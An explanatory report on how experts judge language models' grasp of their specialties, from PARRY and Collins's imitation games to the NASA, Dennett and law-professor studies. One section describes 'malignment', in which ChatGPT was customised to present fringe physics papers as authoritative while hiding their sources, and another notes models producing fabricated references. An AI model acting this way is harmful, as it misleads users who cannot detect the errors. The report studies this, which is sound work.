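# How Domain Experts Judge Whether an AI Model Understands Their Specialty

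## What it means for an expert to judge a model's understanding

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently about nearly every specialised subject. It is harder to tell whether the content is sound, and specialists are usually best placed to judge. Companies and researchers therefore ask physicians, lawyers, scientists and mathematicians to assess what the models write. They use these assessments to rank models, train them and decide how far professionals can rely on them. Often they want experts to judge whether the model understands the field, as well as whether a single answer is sound.

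Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center judge a model's answers about their own work. Each scientist picked three papers they had written, wrote twelve questions about them, and thought aloud while reading the answers for the first time. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from December 2023, which worked from passages that a search program retrieved from the papers. It is far behind the models of December 2026, so its error rate is only of historical interest, but the task of an expert reading a model's answers has changed less.

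One of the ten asked, "What is a diffractive optic?" The answer described a device that changes the direction, phase, amplitude or polarisation of light by "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". These are all terms from optics, and the description of what the device does to light is right, but the list of mechanisms leaves out diffraction, which is how the device works and where it gets its name. The scientist noticed the omission, which a reader from a neighbouring field might well have missed. The same scientist also asked how diffractive optics are made and got an account of their properties and uses, about which the scientist commented, "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

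The scientist cannot tell from this one answer whether the model had any grasp of diffraction. It may have had some and produced a bad sentence anyway, or the search program may have fed it the wrong passages. Further questions might settle this.

### Competence that carries over

This report uses "understanding" to mean competence that carries over to new cases, new uses and objections. Someone who understands diffractive optics can work out that a diffractive lens focuses red light closest to the lens, whereas an ordinary glass lens does this with blue. They can choose a diffractive lens for a job no textbook describes. They can also answer a colleague who objects that the lens is made of glass and so must work by refraction.

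Similar definitions are common in the literature. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) counts a machine as having scientific understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes testing for understanding with questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that a program with a general method for addition is competent at it, even if no human adds that way. They do not count a program as competent if it only looks up answers in a giant table of memorised sums, however many it gets right, because it cannot work out a sum outside the table.

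Understanding also has a scope. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines it relative to a stated set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, so a model might understand undergraduate optics but not lens manufacture. "I don't know" can score well on such a test when it is the right answer, as it is to the question of whether P equals NP, which is unsolved.

A probe is a question or task chosen to find out whether competence goes beyond fluent wording. The study's instructions allowed the NASA scientists to ask probing questions, and several of the ten did. One made part of a question easy and part of it very hard. Another wrote misleading questions to see whether the model would go along with them. A third asked about a safety system's benefits during "nominal operation", though the system engages only in a crash, and the model missed the contradiction.

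Philosophers dispute whether passing any number of probes could establish understanding. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer able to pass for a person in written conversation should count as intelligent. John Searle replied in 1980 with the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies convince people outside that a Chinese speaker is in there. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the retort that behaviour is also our only evidence that other people understand. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do, and that the same outputs could occur without the mental state. Vannacci (2026),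 in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, adds that engineers know a model's behaviour comes from statistical prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that this explains the behaviour without any appeal to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, had already disputed this view, arguing that knowing a model learned to predict tokens tells us little about how it does so, and that research on the internals of models has found structures that serve some of the functions of concepts. As of October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided".

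Studies of expert judgement measure behaviour because raters have little else to go on. A physician reading an answer on a screen cannot inspect the model's internal activity. Even if Searle is right that the man in his Chinese room does not understand Chinese, this is little help to the physician, because the man by stipulation answers as a Chinese speaker would and no question could expose him. The physician is more concerned that the model may stop giving good answers when the next patient differs from the last, and behaviour can reveal that. The studies adopt what *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls an "ability-based" account of understanding, rather than a "model-based" account, which would also require the right internal representations.

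### Why fluent prose is better evidence about people

An expert can reasonably infer that a colleague knows the subject when the colleague uses the right terms, puts the considerations in the right order and sounds sure of them. This is because people mostly learn the language of a field by working in it with others who correct them. Someone could learn the language without learning the subject, but it would take great effort for little reward, and a few questions would probably reveal the lack of knowledge.

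Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. It is informative because people who have the quality in question can produce it more easily than people who lack it. Writing used to be a signal of this kind. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models arrived, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success.

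Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters with one click. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' records of past jobs. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters the tool had written.

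The mechanism seems to apply even more strongly to a model itself, although a cover letter is not a scientific answer and these studies concern people using models rather than the models' own knowledge. A model's training consists largely of predicting text by experts and non-experts, and terminology, layout and an assured tone are among the most regular features of expert text. A model can acquire these features without the years of practice that make them informative in a person. It can acquire modesty from text as well. Some of the NASA scientists admired the model's statements about what it could not do, yet in an earlier phase of the study its output had also said that a paper did not state the architecture of a microphone array, which was what the paper set out to explain.

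None of this shows that models lack understanding. A system that has learned some physics can more easily predict the next line of a physics derivation. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which researchers found an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When they turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, the model said it was the bridge, which suggests that the feature helps produce its answers. But Beckmann and Queloz also think that a single model mixes such mechanisms with memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts, and someone reading one good answer cannot see which of these produced it. With people, a few good answers are usually enough because, as *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out, human misunderstandings are few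 and follow patterns. This may not be true of models' misunderstandings.

### Mistakes about the model and mistakes about the answer

A judge can make two opposite errors about a model's understanding. Over-attribution is crediting the model with more understanding than it has, and under-attribution is crediting it with less.

Over-attribution is the better-known mistake. One form is called the ELIZA effect, after a conversational program from the 1960s. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Under-attribution gets less attention, and Millière and Rathkopf think this is partly because researchers want to avoid the ELIZA effect. People accept that a student can pass a test by cheating, or know the material and fail from nerves. With models, researchers usually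 allow for success without understanding but overlook the possibility of failure despite understanding.

One study found that people beat language models at keeping subject and verb in agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better. An expert who types one terse question into a chat window and dislikes the answer may likewise be underestimating the model because it received too little guidance.

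False acceptance occurs when an expert accepts a wrong answer as right, and false rejection occurs when an expert marks a right answer as wrong. Both terms apply to a single answer, so an expert can avoid both errors and still misjudge the model. For example, an expert who correctly accepts ten right answers over-attributes understanding if they infer that the eleventh will also be right and it isn't.

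Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed online survey participants how a model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to get another one right. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, much as they would when judging another person's expertise. For instance, people who saw a model answer an economics calculation correctly thought it more likely to get a basic arithmetic question right, but Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the calculation right and the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a statistical model of these judgements to estimate how well eight language models would perform if people used them only where they felt confident. GPT-4, also from 2023, performed best when users required 50% confidence and worst when they required 99%,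 because its successes made people too sure of it. The participants were not specialists, so the result doesn't directly apply to experts, but experts also have to infer from a few answers how a model will do on other questions.

People can also underestimate a model when they generalize from its answers. In experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people took failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that an AI system was poor overall, though such a system may still do well on other tasks. They also took success on tasks that humans find hard as strong evidence of overall ability.

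A researcher needs ground truth, meaning a standard independent of the rater, to call any of these verdicts a mistake. The standard might be the known author of a text, the outcome of an experiment or a proof that a computer has checked. In the NASA study, it was the text of the papers for many of the questions. An answer key written by other experts is a weaker standard because those experts can be wrong too. Without any such standard, a study can show what experts think of a model but not whether they are right.

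### Four things to ask of an expert

Researchers have put four rather different tasks to experts, and people who cite the results do not always keep them apart.

Researchers may ask an expert whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They know who wrote it, so they can easily check the expert's answer. But the expert is judging how closely the text resembles a specialist's work, and a model can resemble a mediocre specialist.

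An expert may instead choose the better of two answers. In a blind comparison, the expert does not know who or what wrote either answer, which keeps out prejudice for or against machines. The better answer can still be wrong, and often there is no ground truth beyond the expert's preference.

In grading, an expert scores a single answer, sometimes using a rubric (a written list of criteria). A rubric focuses all raters on the same features, but it also limits them to the features its writer thought of.

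Verification is the slowest task. The expert checks the answer one claim or inference at a time until one fails or all pass.

The answer about diffractive optics reads like a textbook, so it could pass as a person's work. Experts could also prefer it to a vaguer answer, and it would earn partial credit under a rubric with marks for mentioning phase and polarisation. It would fail verification if the verifier checked the list of processes and not just the sentence around it. But even experts don't check everything. When answers came with full references, only one of the ten NASA scientists set out to check them. Another found a false reference by accident, after noticing mistakes in their own name.

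An expert learns the most about an answer by verifying it, but this doesn't establish whether the model would do as well on other questions. To find that out, the expert has to ask new ones.

### How much two experts agree

Where ground truth is missing, researchers often fall back on agreement between raters. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

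kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose that two raters each judge the same 100 answers, with these results:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **Rater A rejects** | 10 | 10 |

The raters agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 80%. Each rater accepts 80 answers and rejects 20. If they judged independently, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

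That figure is much less reassuring than 80% because, as the table shows, rater B accepted half of the 20 answers that rater A rejected. If the purpose is to catch bad answers, the two raters are not interchangeable.

Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the raters. If both raters had accepted 40 answers, both had rejected another 40, and each had rejected 10 that the other accepted, observed agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. So comparing kappas is risky when the share of good answers differs a lot between studies.

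Kappa also does not measure accuracy. If 15 of the 70 answers that both raters accepted were wrong, every number above would stay the same. Raters can agree because they share a blind spot, as when two scientists who never check references both find no problem with them.

### Why training and oversight depend on raters

Expert verdicts also shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The raters' judgments are the process's only source of information about what is true. Training therefore discourages errors that raters notice, but encourages errors they miss in answers whose prose they like. Consistent false acceptances teach the model to repeat errors, and consistent false rejections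 teach it to avoid correct answers.

Specialists are useful as raters because they notice different faults than a model's developer does. When the NASA study's team labelled the faults in a first batch of 68 answers, 15 of the 49 kinds of label came only from the domain experts and 14 only from the model's developer. In one answer, the developer saw a lack of detail, while the expert saw that the sequence of tests was muddled.

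But even specialists cannot fully check a model's work alone when it is too long, too quick or too difficult. Methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight. A supervisor might split a task into pieces small enough to verify, have another model point out flaws, or have two models argue opposite sides. All these methods still require a person to recognise a flaw when shown it. They work only if they make that person better at detecting flaws, and they can backfire if they only make the person more confident.

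The NASA study included a modest aid of this kind. After their free reading, the scientists reviewed the answers again using a list of 34 questions about possible faults. Several who had passed over the references the first time now found fabricated ones. They also found the list exhausting.

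## Specialists asked to tell a real person from an imitation

In 1972 Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, and his colleague Franklin Hilf sent pairs of typed interviews to psychiatrists across the United States. One interview in each pair was with a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia, and the other was with a computer program called PARRY. The psychiatrists had to say which was which, and they did about as well as random guessing.

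Colby and Hilf published an account of how PARRY worked, so there is no need to speculate about what the psychiatrists were judging.

### How PARRY worked

The psychiatrists saw a 1971 version of the program. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes it as a simulation of someone who checks every remark for malice before attending to anything else.

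An interviewer typed one sentence or question at a time. The program searched it for stored word patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It treated "You are mentally ill" as an insult, "You belong in a hospital" as an attempt at control, and "Does the Mafia know you are here?" as a threat. It classified "I believe what you say is true" as benevolent.

The program then adjusted three numbers, which Colby and Hilf called fear, anger and mistrust. Insults and attempts at control raised anger, and threats raised fear. Mistrust depended on the other two and rose with them. Benevolent and neutral remarks lowered the numbers.

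PARRY picked every reply from lists its makers had written, based on the class of the latest remark, the topics covered so far and the three numbers for anger, fear and mistrust. If the interviewer insulted it when anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, it picked from a list of hostile replies, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" If it recognised nothing in the remark, it replied with a request for clarification, continued the current topic or started a new one. The "strong" version had a set of delusions about the Mafia, and its numbers rose faster than those of the "weak" version, which only hinted at suspicion.

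Colby and Hilf presented this work as a theory of paranoia. They did not claim that the program understood English well, and they wrote that its handling of language needed work. They reasoned that if experts could not distinguish the program's behaviour from that of patients, the simulation had succeeded, at least as far as the test could measure.

### The 1972 test

Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by teletype, a kind of typewriter that sends messages over a wire. To avoid irrelevant questions, Colby and Hilf did not tell them that either interviewee was a program. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) adds that only three patients took part, one of them six times. It also reports that a colleague corrected misspellings in the psychiatrists' messages to PARRY before the program received them, because it could not handle misspelled words, but that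 nobody corrected the messages to the patients.

Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interviewee in each pair was a program, and asked them which one it was. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). Critics might say that psychiatrists know patients but not programs, so Colby and Hilf also wrote to 100 members of a computer scientists' association. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%).

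These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 66%, so perhaps as many as two-thirds of the profession would have chosen correctly. The program was still clearly hard to spot from a transcript, for reasons that have little to do with how much it understood.

The most important is the disorder that Colby chose to simulate. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, point out that people expect irrational and obsessive behaviour from someone with paranoia, so a program's failure to process a sentence can look like a symptom. The interviewers' tape-recorded comments, some of which appear in *Validation*, show this. When the strong version brought up the underworld, one psychiatrist typed "How do you mean?" and got the reply "Shouldn't I be?", which didn't fit the question. The psychiatrist remarked that the question hadn't worked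 too well. PARRY answered the next question with another question, and the psychiatrist called this evasiveness "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. Two exchanges later the psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist recognised this as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. The overall rating for paranoia had already reached the maximum of 9, and it stayed there until the end.

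The psychiatrist's training contributed to this over-attribution. Someone who knew nothing about paranoia might have found the replies just odd, but the psychiatrist had a good theory of why a person would reply like that, and used it to supply motives that the program didn't have.

The interviews were also short and undemanding. In the sample that Colby and Hilf printed, the interviewer gives PARRY thirteen questions and prompts, most of which invite the patient to say more about something. A stock remark about a visit to the racetrack is a passable response to "Tell me something about yourself". Because the interviewers had no reason to look for a machine, they had no reason to ask anything harder. The people who knew about the machine could only read the answers to someone else's questions.

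### Replies in random order

Colby's group then ran a control whose result casts doubt on the test. They built a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random from the same stock. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of patients, to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) correctly identified the program.

A program can pass this test while ignoring everything the interviewer types, so PARRY's own pass is not evidence that it followed the conversation. Colby accepted this and wrote in *Validation* that when a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

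The group learned much more from psychiatrists by asking them to rate specific qualities of each reply. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, report that they sent paired transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists. Each judge rated the replies for four of twelve qualities, which included anger, delusions, bizarreness and failure to comprehend language. The patients' replies scored about twice as high as PARRY's for delusions (3.06 against 1.51), while PARRY's scored higher for anger, suspiciousness, bizarreness and failure to comprehend.

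The random version did worse than PARRY on bizarreness and disordered thought, but the difference between the two programs on failure to comprehend was not statistically significant. When psychiatrists rated comprehension directly, they noticed that PARRY had less of it than the patients, and they could not reliably distinguish PARRY from a program that had none. The transcripts contained evidence of this weakness, but asking "Which is the machine?" had not brought it out.

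### When the judges asked the questions

Colby and Hilf wrote in 1972 that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves. They admitted that their 1971 model could not pass this stricter test "because of its linguistic and conceptual limitations".

Jon Heiser, Colby and others published a partial version of such a test in 1979. The program had changed by then, and its pattern matching could skip words it did not recognise. According to Rapp's summary in *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (1990), ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY over a terminal, in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes held a few days apart. They knew they might be talking to a program, and after every exchange they recorded whether they thought they were and how confident they felt. Five of the ten ended up with the right answer.

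The judges' five correct answers out of ten seem to contradict the admission of 1972, since the judges were now alert and free to ask whatever they wanted. But there are two reasons not to make much of this result. With only ten judges, it is consistent with a true rate of correct answers anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The judges were also psychiatrists conducting diagnostic interviews, which are designed to bring out symptoms, and PARRY was built to produce symptoms.

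Rapp also quotes a conversation that went differently. Someone asked PARRY how it would support itself outside the hospital, and whether it could pay rent and buy food when it got out. It replied that it was about eight o'clock, probably because the question contained the word "when". Asked what that had to do with the question, it said that being in the hospital wasn't helping. A few lines later it was asking about bookmakers. Someone with no expertise in psychiatry could expose the problem just by asking about something practical and insisting on an answer.

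### A sociologist among physicists

PARRY could imitate a patient without any information about patients' lives. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, studied much better-informed imitators, people who know a great deal about a field but have never worked in it, starting with himself.

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime produced by accelerating masses. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that in 1972 he first interviewed the physicists searching for these waves, who were arguing about whether one of them had already found some. He went back repeatedly, and by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical discussions. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Collins repeated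 a dissenting scientist's argument that the project did not know enough about noise in its 40-metre prototype to start building 4-kilometre detectors. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough, and that a detector a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

In the mid-2000s Collins tested whether he could pass for a physicist in writing. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which a second physicist from the field and Collins each answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Jim Giles reported in *Nature* in 2006 that seven could not decide and two chose Collins.

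One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. The physicist and Collins both answered that it is, but Collins also compared it with bar-shaped detectors, which respond best to waves arriving at right angles to their length. A judge could easily think the longer answer was the more expert one.

This version of the test had nine judges but only one imitator, so it was hard to say how difficult the questions were. In a better-designed later version, a Cardiff physicist asked eight technical questions, and the respondents included Collins, other sociologists, gravitational-wave physicists and physicists from other fields. Collins's marks compared well with the gravitational-wave physicists' and were markedly better than the other participants'. This result is much more informative than PARRY's because the comparison groups show that the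 questions separated people who knew the field from people who didn't. The psychiatrists' test could not catch a program replying at random.

### Interactional expertise

Collins had acquired what he calls "interactional expertise", the ability to speak a field's language without being able to do its work. He could discuss noise in a detector but could not help reduce it. People who can do the work have "contributory expertise".

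Collins and Evans base the idea on the claim that a group's language and practices develop together, and that the language would decay if nobody kept up the practices. But they argue that an individual can learn the language without taking part in the practices, by spending enough time with people who speak it. Their early example was Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world in which she could do very little.

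They also propose a stronger version, the "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that they didn't really believe it when they started testing it on blind people in 2007. They expected to find a point at which blind participants could no longer talk like the sighted, and were surprised not to. The hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove, because someone who fails may not have had enough exposure to the language, and someone who passes may have picked up some of the practice.

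Evans and Collins also used the game outside science. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* mentions questions such as whether atheists can pretend to be Christians.

Interactional expertise complicates the usual warning that a model may talk fluently without understanding. Collins's only skill in gravitational-wave physics was talking about it, yet he could answer questions he had not seen before and argue with the director of LIGO. If understanding is competence that carries over to new cases and objections, he seems to have understood a good deal of the field.

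Collins has long argued against crediting computers with interactional expertise, even though a language model also learns from language without practising anything. In the 1990s he agreed with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that a learner does not need a human-like body, but he still held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised. Collins and Evans see a field's language as a social activity full of tacit knowledge, well beyond its words and grammar. People learn it, in their view, by talking with members of the group.

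Whether this excludes language models depends on how much of that knowledge is written down. Physicists surely write some of it down when they argue in print, in referee reports and on mailing lists, but they may not write down other parts, such as a shared sense of whose results to ignore. Collins tried to show the importance of this unwritten knowledge in a study of language models.

### The "malignment" study

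*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) begins with two informal probes of a panel of unnamed models. In one, the researchers asked the models to write up a supposed discovery for a physics journal, in which LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair, because such a heavy system produces waves too low in frequency for LIGO's method of analysis.

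This is a good test, because the false premises look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the field. It is a bit less conclusive than it looks, because the prompt presented the detection as a fact and asked for a paper about it. A model might have written the paper without raising an objection it could have made if asked. To tell ignorance from compliance, someone would have to ask the same models whether LIGO could detect such a system.

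The main study used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Two physicists, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetism, and no accepted theory predicts its value. Their colleagues uploaded each set of papers to a customised version of ChatGPT and instructed it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per field, and the rest took a few hours more.

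The physicists then wrote simple questions and marked the answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT got marks between 6 and 10, and the customised version got between 0 and 2. The customised version said, for example, that LIGO had detected real signals but that they were not ripples in spacetime. One question on the other topic was whether a formula could express the fine-structure constant using the Madelung constant, a number from the physics of crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT said there was no known relationship and got 7 and 8 from the two physicists. The customised version said yes, and both gave it 0.

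The physicists agreed on which answers were badly wrong, but agreed less about the good ones. Ordinary ChatGPT wrote that nobody had yet explained the fine-structure constant but that it could probably be derived from a deeper theory. One physicist gave this answer 6 and the other 10. The physicists' own answer was "we don't know yet".

Collins and colleagues call this kind of interference "malignment" because it uses the same methods developers use to align a model with acceptable values. They also conclude that scientists save time by knowing what not to read, which they learn mostly from each other, face to face. Scientists know who is reliable and which ideas the field has stopped taking seriously. A model has had no such contact. On this account, it usually gives mainstream answers because mainstream papers outnumber fringe ones on the internet, not because it can judge between them.

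The authors anticipate the objection that some of the viXra papers might turn out to be right. They seem right to answer that this makes no difference, because the demonstration is about how easily someone could push a model towards any chosen view without the user knowing.

More seriously, the experiment does not test the claim about judgement. The customised model was following instructions to treat the fringe papers as authoritative and to leave out the comparison with mainstream work. A physicist given the same instructions could produce the same answers while still being able to judge the papers. Without these instructions, GPT-5.1 gave the mainstream view on every question. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the statistics of its training text, and they may be right, but a model that could recognise a bad argument would have given the same answers. One could separate the two explanations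 by giving a model unfamiliar papers, some fringe and some sound, with their sources hidden, and asking which deserve a physicist's time.

The study's evidence about fluency is stronger. The three authors who were not physicists, including Collins, could not see what was wrong with the customised model's answers until the physicists explained it. Collins has spent more than four decades around gravitational-wave physicists, so if he missed the problems, most readers have little chance of seeing them. However, this is an anecdote about three people, and the study did not test the answers on the public.

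### The philosopher and the model

In the experiments on PARRY and on Collins, the judges compared a real member of a group with an imitation. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser instead asked whether experts could distinguish one particular person from a model trained on his writing.

The person was Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Dennett's books and articles so that its output would resemble them. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each without picking out the best ones. Judges then saw all five answers to a question and tried to find Dennett's, so someone guessing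 would be right 20% of the time.

| Judges | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett's work | 51% |
| 302 readers of philosophy blogs | 48% |
| 98 ordinary participants recruited online | near chance |

The ordinary participants had the slightly different task of finding the answer written by a human philosopher. The experts did much better than chance but fell well short of the 80% the researchers had expected.

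The experts were right about half the time when choosing among five answers, well above the one in five expected from guessing. The blog readers did nearly as well, which is more surprising. Perhaps general familiarity with philosophy was enough to rule out the weak answers, and years of studying Dennett added little. The blog readers had also chosen to take part, and many of them probably knew Dennett's work.

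As in the PARRY transcripts, nobody could ask a follow-up question. Each answer was short, so the model only had to avoid a blunder for a paragraph. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not claim that GPT-3 understood philosophy. Dennett himself thought most of its answers were pretty good and a few were nonsense, and he would have been happy to put his name to some of them.

GPT-3 is now a historical system, so these percentages are no guide to how Dennett scholars would fare against a model of December 2026.

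### What identification measures

In an identification task, we know who wrote each answer, but a judge can name the author correctly for reasons unrelated to understanding. An expert might recognise Dennett by his jokes, for example. Even if all 25 experts had identified his answer every time, GPT-3's answers could still have been sound philosophy in a slightly different style.

Saygin and colleagues report that a judge at the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, mistook a human participant for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. The contest was an annual competition for programs that try to pass as human. Models now routinely know more than any one person, so judges may be able to identify them by looking for superhuman recall.

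Passing is evidence of competence only if an imitator without that competence would have failed. Alan Turing's 1950 proposal included such a comparison, although most later accounts leave it out. Judges first try to tell a woman from a man who is pretending to be one. A computer then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the judges make mistakes as often as before. The physicists and sociologists who answered the same questions as Collins provided a similar comparison, as did the random version of PARRY, with a much less favorable result.

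Even in a well-controlled test, a pass is evidence only about the kind of question the judges asked. Collins's marks are good evidence that he could talk about gravitational-wave detectors, but no evidence that he could align a laser.

Learning who wrote an answer can also change what an expert thinks of it. Turing observed that people are little tempted to credit a machine with intelligence when they can explain and predict what it does. An expert who works out that a model wrote an answer may therefore mark it down for that reason alone, which would be under-attribution. Later researchers had law professors and scientists judge whether AI work or their colleagues' work was better, without telling them who wrote each piece.

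## Law professors and scientists comparing AI work with colleagues' work

In autumn 2024, Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko gave students in a contracts course an AI tutor. It got the law wrong often enough that his team had to monitor every conversation and correct its mistakes. Newer models were available by the next summer, and Nyarko wanted to know whether students could use one without supervision, according to *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School interview with him.

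*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) reports the experiment that followed, in which contracts professors compared AI answers with their colleagues' answers without knowing which were which.

### Forty questions about contracts

Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, each submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, ten of each of four types. Recall questions ask what a case or statute provides, and doctrine questions ask for an explanation of a concept. Hypotheticals apply the law to invented facts. In one, A offers to sell B an autographed poster for $20, but only if B accepts in 100-foot sky-writing, and B accepts by telegram. Policy questions ask for the reasons behind a rule, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

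Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The instructions allowed about three minutes per answer and discouraged research. Two Google systems answered the same questions in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from its training alone, while NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model, could also consult the casebook. Newer models have since surpassed both.

To match the answers for length, the researchers measured the sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions. The middle half ran from 50 to 108 words, with an average of about 90. They told the models to stay in that range, aim for 90 words, and go up to 155 only if the question required it. They also told them to avoid bullet points and filler and to answer as a professor would in office hours. Afterwards they standardised the formatting of all the answers and, according to Nyarko,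 deleted openings in which a model described itself as an AI. They left in friendly remarks such as "This is a great question!" because the professors had written those too.

In the last stage, each professor read two answers to a question and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. Hiding who wrote each answer was important because the lawyers and law students in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) tended to prefer a document when it was labeled as written by a person.

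The professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two AI answers. Gemini's answers beat the professors' answers 75.9% of the time, and NotebookLM's did 74.8% of the time. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers at least 56% of the time. The most successful professor's answers won about half of their comparisons with the models' answers, and the least successful professor's won 3%.

The type of question made little difference. Gemini did best on recall of cases and statutes (77.2%) and worst on hypotheticals (74.2%), with doctrine and policy in between. NotebookLM followed the same pattern, from 76.8% down to 72.7%. Having the casebook didn't help NotebookLM. When the judges compared the two systems directly, they chose it only about 40% of the time.

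Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. The flag rate was 3.5% for AI answers and 12.1% for professors' answers. Rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

### What the professors were choosing

The researchers told the judges to go with their overall judgement, though the instructions mentioned doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching. The judges did not grade the answers for legal correctness. The low rate of harm flags suggests they noticed few serious errors in the AI answers. But in the researchers' trial runs, a choice took about 45 seconds, enough time to spot an obvious error but not to look up an unfamiliar exception.

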